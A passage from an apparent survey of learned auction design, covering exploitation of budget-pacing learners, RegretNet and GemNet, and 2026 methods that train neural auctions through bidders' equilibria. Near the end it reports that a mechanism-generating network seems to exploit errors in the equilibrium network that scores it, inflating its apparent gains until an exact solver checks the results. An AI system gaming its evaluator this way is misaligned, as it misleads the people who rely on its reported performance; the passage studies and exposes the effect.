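A rival bidder can also exploit a learner, especially when both have budgets. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study a common way of spending a budget evenly. The learner bids a multiple λ of its value and updates it after each round:

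next λ = current λ + η × (budget per round − amount just spent),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The rule is entirely predictable, so a rival could try to keep the learner permanently out of step.

A rival with a budget may gain by varying its own spending. Suppose spending $2 a round would win it $4 of value, while spending $4 a round would win it $10. With a budget that averages $2 a round, it does better to spend $4 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, which wins it an average of $5 a round. Fikioris and colleagues prove that a rival with one budget never needs more than two such phases if the learner responds fully in each.

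The benchmark is the value of the best plan of this kind. Over T rounds of a repeated second-price auction, no strategy against the λ rule can beat this benchmark by more than an amount proportional to T^(2/3), so the extra gain per round shrinks to zero as T grows. The result extends to first-price auctions if the learner can only choose multiples of its value. It also requires that the learner's nonzero values not be tiny compared with the rival's. Without that condition, a rival can gain considerably more by exploiting the periods when the learner is still adjusting.

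## Neural auctions trained through the bidders' equilibrium, 2026

A platform that considers only truthful auctions need not predict how bids will change, because bidders bid their values under every rule it tries. Myerson's formula gives the truthful auction that earns the most for one item, but no such formula exists for several items, even with two bidders, so researchers have trained neural networks to look for good auctions. In October 2026 Ho and colleagues dropped the truthfulness requirement. Their network learns auctions in which winners pay their own bids, and the training recomputes the bidders' equilibrium as the auction changes.

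### Networks that are nearly truthful

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) represented an auction by a pair of neural networks called RegretNet. One network takes all the bids and computes the probability that each bidder gets each item. The other charges each bidder a fraction of the amount it bid for those items, so a truthful bidder never expects to pay more than they are worth to it.

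Training draws values from a known distribution, enters them as bids, and adjusts the networks to raise revenue. With no further condition, the networks would learn to charge everyone their full bid, and bidders would stop telling the truth. Dütting and colleagues therefore require each bidder's regret to be zero, where

regret = average of (gain from the bidder's best lie − gain from telling the truth),

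and the other bidders' bids stay fixed. (For the low-regret advertisers on Bing, the word referred to a whole series of bids. Here it concerns a single auction.) For each sampled set of values, an inner search looks for every bidder's best lie, and a penalty pushes the regret towards zero. This is easier than computing an equilibrium, because only one bidder changes its bid at a time.

RegretNet recovered nearly all the optimal multi-item auctions that theorists had worked out, and it handled up to five bidders and ten items. However, its penalty needs careful tuning. When Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) applied the settings that worked for one bidder and two items to five bidders and ten items, revenue was about 30% lower than with the right settings. Their paper, *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, replaces the changing penalty with a fixed objective. It also replaces the inner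 search for the best lie with a second network, the misreporter, which learns to predict that lie from the bidders' values. The auction network and the misreporter train against each other.

Rahme and colleagues took their objective from a result about auctions with one bidder. A seller can convert an auction with revenue P and regret R into an exactly truthful one with revenue (√P − √R)². If P is 1 and R is 0.01, the formula guarantees only 0.81, so removing even a small regret may sacrifice a lot of revenue. Whether the formula holds for several bidders was an open problem, but they used it in that setting anyway, and their auctions earned about as much as RegretNet's.

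Measured regret is also only as good as the search for lies. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, first found the best lie about each item separately, then started the full search from those lies instead of relying on random starting points. They rechecked several networks, including RegretFormer, a later design. With three bidders and ten items, the results were:

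| Network | Revenue | Regret with the original search | Regret with the better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Rahme and colleagues' network | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer's higher revenue assumes truthful bids from bidders who would have good reason to lie.

### An exact guarantee from menus

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) removed the regret altogether by using a different description of truthful auctions, as menus. In a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5, each bidder in effect chooses from a menu with two entries: nothing for free, or the item at the higher of the rival's bid and 0.5. The bidder's own bid selects an entry but can't change the menu, so bidding its value gets it the entry it likes best. GemNet learns such menus for several items, using networks that receive only the rivals'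 bids. An entry can include a chance of getting an item.

Bidders' choices may clash. If both menus offered the same item at a flat price of 0.5, both bidders might take it. Training penalises such clashes but leaves a few. Wang and colleagues then adjust the prices until, at every point on a grid of possible bidder values, no bidder prefers an entry that clashes with a rival's choice. They add a safety margin, based on how fast the networks' outputs can change, to cover the values between grid points. They prove that the final auction is exactly truthful and never sells an item twice.

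GemNet's results table lists revenue of 0.878 for two bidders and two items, with all values uniform between 0 and 1. (The paper's text gives 0.8979 for this case, but Ho and colleagues use the lower figure.) Selling each item separately in its own optimal auction earns 0.833.

### Auctions that have to stay non-truthful

According to the revelation principle, a designer can reproduce any equilibrium of any auction with a truthful one. The designer asks bidders for their values and places their equilibrium bids for them. In the first-price example with two uniform bidders and no reserve, the designer would bid half of each reported value. A platform that can choose any rule therefore normally loses no revenue by considering only truthful auctions.

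Many platforms are not free to use an auction that rewards truthful bidding. Display exchanges adopted first-price auctions partly because advertisers distrusted the prices they were charged in second-price auctions. An exchange that has promised to charge winners their bids can still choose its reserves and ranking rule, but a network trained on truthful bids can't predict the revenue from those choices.

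The principle can also fail when a bidder's value limits what it can bid. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a single buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the buyer can bid more than 1 only if its value is below 2/3. The seller charges 1/3 for a bid above 1 and 2/3 for any lower positive bid. A buyer with a value between 1/3 and 2/3 bids above 1 and pays 1/3, and a buyer with a higher value pays 2/3. Average revenue is 1/3, whereas Myerson's truthful auction earns 1/4, because the limit on bids lets the seller recognise buyers with high values. The limit is artificial, since it restricts exactly the buyers who can afford to bid more, but the example shows that truthful auctions do not always earn the most revenue.

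### The slope of revenue at equilibrium

Let x stand for the parameters of the auction and y for the parameters of all the bidders' strategies, each of which turns a bidder's values into bids. Bidder i's loss gᵢ(x, y) is minus its expected gain, and the seller's loss f(x, y) is minus expected revenue. If y\*(x) is the equilibrium under auction x, the seller wants to

minimise over x:  F(x) = f(x, y\*(x)).

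To improve x step by step, the seller needs the slope of F, including the effect of x on the equilibrium. Let V(x, y) be the list of slopes ∂gᵢ/∂yᵢ, one block per bidder. At an equilibrium no bidder can reduce its loss by a small change in strategy, so V(x, y\*(x)) = 0. Because this holds for every x, its derivative is also zero:

∂V/∂x + J × dy\*/dx = 0,

where J = ∂V/∂y is the Jacobian, the table of how each strategy parameter affects each slope in V. If J is invertible, the implicit function theorem gives dy\*/dx = −J⁻¹ × ∂V/∂x. Substituting this into the chain rule gives

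∇F = ∂f/∂x − (∂V/∂x)ᵀ × (J⁻¹)ᵀ × ∂f/∂y,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.

The first term is the effect at fixed bids, which is all that ERM measures. The product after it is the second-order effect, and each of its factors has a meaning:

- ∂V/∂x is how a change in the auction alters each bidder's incentive to adjust its strategy.
- J⁻¹ converts those incentives into the final changes in strategy, after bidders have also reacted to one another.
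- ∂f/∂y is what the changes in strategy are worth to the seller.

Bottou and colleagues' formula for Bing has the same structure, but each advertiser has a single bid, and the platform would measure the slopes in live auctions. In the 2026 method, each strategy is a neural network, and a computer calculates the slopes from sampled values.

A small example isolates the second-order effect. Suppose bidder 2's best bid equals the auction setting x, bidder 1's best bid is half of bidder 2's, and revenue equals bidder 1's bid. In equilibrium, bidder 2 bids x and bidder 1 bids x/2, so revenue rises by ½ for each unit increase in x. If the bids are held fixed, changing x has no effect on revenue, so an analyst who assumed fixed bids would see no reason to change it.

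The Jacobian requires a lot of computation when the strategies are neural networks. It has a row and a column for every strategy parameter, so 1,000 parameters produce a matrix of a million second derivatives, and the seller has to solve a linear system with that matrix at every step.

### Replacing the Jacobian with a second game

Ho and colleagues instead solve a second game that differs slightly from the first. In the simple version, they add δf to every bidder's loss, as if each bidder received a small share δ of the revenue. The equilibrium then shifts from y\* to about

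y\* − δ × J⁻¹ × ∂f/∂y.

Dividing the shift by δ and multiplying by (∂V/∂x)ᵀ gives an estimate of the second-order effect. The multiplication also needs no second derivatives, because the difference in ∂gᵢ/∂x between the two equilibria gives the same result.

However, the estimate contains J⁻¹, and the correct formula contains its transpose. The two are equal if the bidders in every pair influence each other's incentives equally, which is unusual in an auction between a strong bidder and a weak one. In the small example, the influence runs only from bidder 2 to bidder 1. If each gets a share δ of the revenue, bidder 1 raises its bid by δ. Bidder 2 takes bidder 1's bid as given, so it sees no way to affect revenue and keeps its bid the same. Since x acts only through bidder 2, the method estimates a slope of 0 instead of ½.

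The correct calculation has to trace influence backwards, from the bid that brings in revenue to the bids that affect it. Ho and colleagues do this by starting from the quantity V(x, y) · (y − y\*), whose slope with respect to y is

V + Jᵀ(y − y\*).

Subtracting V leaves the transposed Jacobian they need. Calculating that slope directly would again take second derivatives, so they approximate the quantity by moving each strategy a little farther from equilibrium and recording the change in that bidder's loss:

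φ(y) = (1/ε) × Σⱼ [gⱼ(yⱼ + ε(yⱼ − yⱼ\*), rivals' strategies) − gⱼ(y)].

In the corrected game, bidder i minimises φ − gᵢ + δf. Its equilibrium approximately satisfies

Jᵀ(y − y\*) + δ × ∂f/∂y = 0.

In the two-bidder example, bidder 1 now moves by δ and bidder 2 by δ/2, which gives the correct slope of ½. With ε = 0.01, the estimate is 0.490. This game is only a way to compute the slope, and no real bidder plays it. Ho and colleagues prove that for a given game the error is at most proportional to Nδ + ε, where N is the number of bidders.

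### Convergence, and following one equilibrium

The convergence theorem assumes that the bidders' game is strongly monotone, meaning that for some positive μ and any two sets of strategies y and y′,

(V(x, y′) − V(x, y)) · (y′ − y) ≥ μ × ‖y′ − y‖².

If the bidders' incentives push strategies back toward equilibrium more strongly the farther away they are, the game has exactly one equilibrium. If the losses are also smooth enough, the method finds an auction where the slope of revenue is at most of order s, using a number of gradient calculations proportional to N²/s², ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the remaining slope ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many calculations. A slope near zero does not prove that the auction is the best one, because revenue may have several peaks.

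The corrected game is strongly monotone only near the original equilibrium, so Ho and colleagues keep δ small and start solving the corrected game from that equilibrium.

Strategies represented by neural networks can't satisfy strong monotonicity everywhere. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameters y but not the bids, so several values of y give the same equilibrium bids. Auctions can also have several equilibria with different bids, or none. For the auction experiments, Ho and colleagues assume strong monotonicity only near each local equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing strategy slightly.

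The method then follows one local equilibrium as the auction changes. Training starts with a network that imitates a first-price auction and with bidders who bid their values. After each small change to the auction, the search for the new equilibrium begins at the previous one. If the first search starts close enough to an equilibrium and the changes are small enough, the strategies provably stay on one continuous path of local equilibria. The result may depend on where that path begins, and real bidders could settle in a different equilibrium. The method also does not check whether a bidder in a local equilibrium could gain from a large change in its bids.

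### Three auctions with two bidders

The network gives each bidder a score for each item, based on that bidder's own bids, and gives the seller a score for keeping the item. The highest score wins, and a winning bidder pays its bid. The network learns something like a ranking rule and a reserve, while the payment rule stays fixed.

During training, a higher score makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it. Without this softening, the effect of changing the rule at fixed bids may not have a finite slope. In the earlier first-price example with a reserve of 0.25, many bids lie just above the reserve. Raising the reserve to 0.26 with bids fixed excludes every bidder with a value below 0.33 and lowers revenue from 0.375 to 0.363. As the increase in the reserve shrinks, this loss per unit of increase grows without limit. Once bidders respond to the reserve of 0.26, revenue rises to 0.377.

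Ho and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of values at the start of each run and used them throughout training.

| Bidders' values | Revenue of learned auction | Revenue of truthful benchmark | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, both uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.404 | 0.417 (optimal) | 97% |
| One item, uniform on 0 to 4/3 and 0 to 4/5 | 0.435 | 0.453 (optimal) | 96% |
| Two items, all uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.842 | 0.878 (GemNet) | 96% |

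In the first setting, a first-price auction earns 0.333 with no reserve and the maximum, 0.417, with a reserve of 0.5. The learned auction captured about 85% of that difference, so a seller who knew the theory would earn more by setting the reserve than by using the network.

The second setting is harder to solve with a single reserve. The optimal truthful auction sets a reserve of 0.667 for the strong bidder and 0.4 for the weak one. It also favours the weak bidder, who wins with a value of 0.60 against a strong bidder with a value of 0.80. The learned auction has to produce a similar allocation from bids that both bidders have shaded below their values.

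For two items, separate first-price auctions with reserves of 0.5 would earn 0.833 in equilibrium, only 1% less than the learned auction. But two copies of the network's own single-item auction would earn 0.808, so learning to sell the items together did help.

Ho and colleagues wanted to find out whether auctions with a simple and transparent payment rule could come close to the truthful benchmarks. They do not claim that non-truthful auctions earn more in these settings. In the single-item settings, no auction can earn more in equilibrium than the benchmark, by the revelation principle, but GemNet's 0.878 is not a proven upper bound. The revenue figures use the hard rule, under which the highest score always wins, while the bidders had adapted to the softened rule. Their bids may therefore not be an exact equilibrium of the auction that produced the figures.

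The method reached higher revenue sooner than two alternatives. One used the exact Jacobian, and its results varied a lot. The other estimated slopes by trying changes to the auction and measuring the results, much as Google's researchers proposed to do with live reserves. When Ho and colleagues added bidders to the single-item auction, the time to compute a slope grew much faster with the exact Jacobian than with their method.

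The computation is still heavy for such small auctions. In the two-item setting, the solver took 40,000 gradient steps to find the bidders' equilibrium and another 2,000 for the corrected game. The algorithm solves both games again after each change to the auction.

### A network that has already learned to solve games

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, use a pretrained network to predict an equilibrium from a table of players' payoffs, which avoids solving a new game at every step. A second network, the mechanism generator, outputs changes to the game. During training, the gradient of the designer's objective passes back through the first network, whose weights stay fixed, to the generator. Once trained, the generator handles a class of problems without a new optimisation for each one.

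Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria rather than Nash equilibria, the kind Ho and colleagues compute, because Nash equilibria are hard to find, a game can have several, and some can vanish abruptly as the game changes. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying. In the coarse version, players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. Players who use no-regret algorithms approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria over time, so the concept suits learning bidders like those on Bing. There are usually many such equilibria, so Thoma and colleagues pick the most random one. If they allow players a tiny gain from disobeying (0.01 in the experiments), the most random equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the game almost everywhere.

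They tested the method on three problems, none of them an auction:

- In contract design, an employer sees only the outcome of a joint task, not who worked on it, and decides what to pay each worker for each outcome.
- In machine scheduling, players choose where to run their jobs, and the designer sets taxes so that the busiest machine finishes sooner.
- In the inverse problem, the designer gets a target pattern of behaviour and has to construct a game with that pattern as its equilibrium.

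The table gives the results for coarse correlated equilibria. Thoma and colleagues scored each design with the network that guided the training, and again with an exact solver.

| Problem | Measure | Score from the network | Score from the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Increase in the employer's gain | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling | Reduction in the busiest machine's finishing time | 0.21 | 0.05 |
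| Inverse problem | Distance from the target (0.40 for uniformly random play) | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The designs still helped on average, but much of the apparent gain disappeared in the first two problems. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator exploits errors in the equilibrium network, and they suggest continuing to train that network on the games the generator produces. The Baidu planner carried the same risk, but there was no exact solver to reveal it.

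With ordinary correlated equilibria, the exact solver computed a gain from contracts of only 0.05, down from 0.25, and nearly half of the contracts left the employer worse off than if it had paid nothing.

The equilibrium network handles two players with at most 16 actions each. That is very small for an auction, where each action in the payoff table is a complete strategy, meaning a bid for each possible value. A bidder with two possible values and four possible bids already has 4² = 16 strategies, and one with four possible values has 4⁴ = 256. The work also grows with the number of combinations of actions, and ten players with 16 actions each have about a trillion. Ho and colleagues avoid such tables by letting bids vary continuously, but they must rerun a solver after each change to the auction, starting from the previous equilibrium.

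### Equilibrium instead of a bid log

Both 2026 methods recalculate the players' response for each mechanism, whereas Microsoft's 2013 method used one fitted behaviour model for every ranking rule. Ho and colleagues derive each response from the bidders' values and the new rule, so their bidders can react to a reserve even if no performance report has shown its effect.

They use no bid logs and no real bidders. The researchers choose the distributions that the values are drawn from, and derive the strategies by assuming that all bidders reach an equilibrium. A platform would first have to estimate the values, probably from past bids, as Yahoo did.

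The speed at which bidders adjust also matters, because the training changes the auction only after the simulated bidders have settled, while a real platform earns money on every bid, including those made while bidders are still adjusting. If bidders need weeks to adjust, as many on Xandr's exchange seem to have done, a platform that updated its auction every week would rarely see the equilibrium bids that the training assumed.
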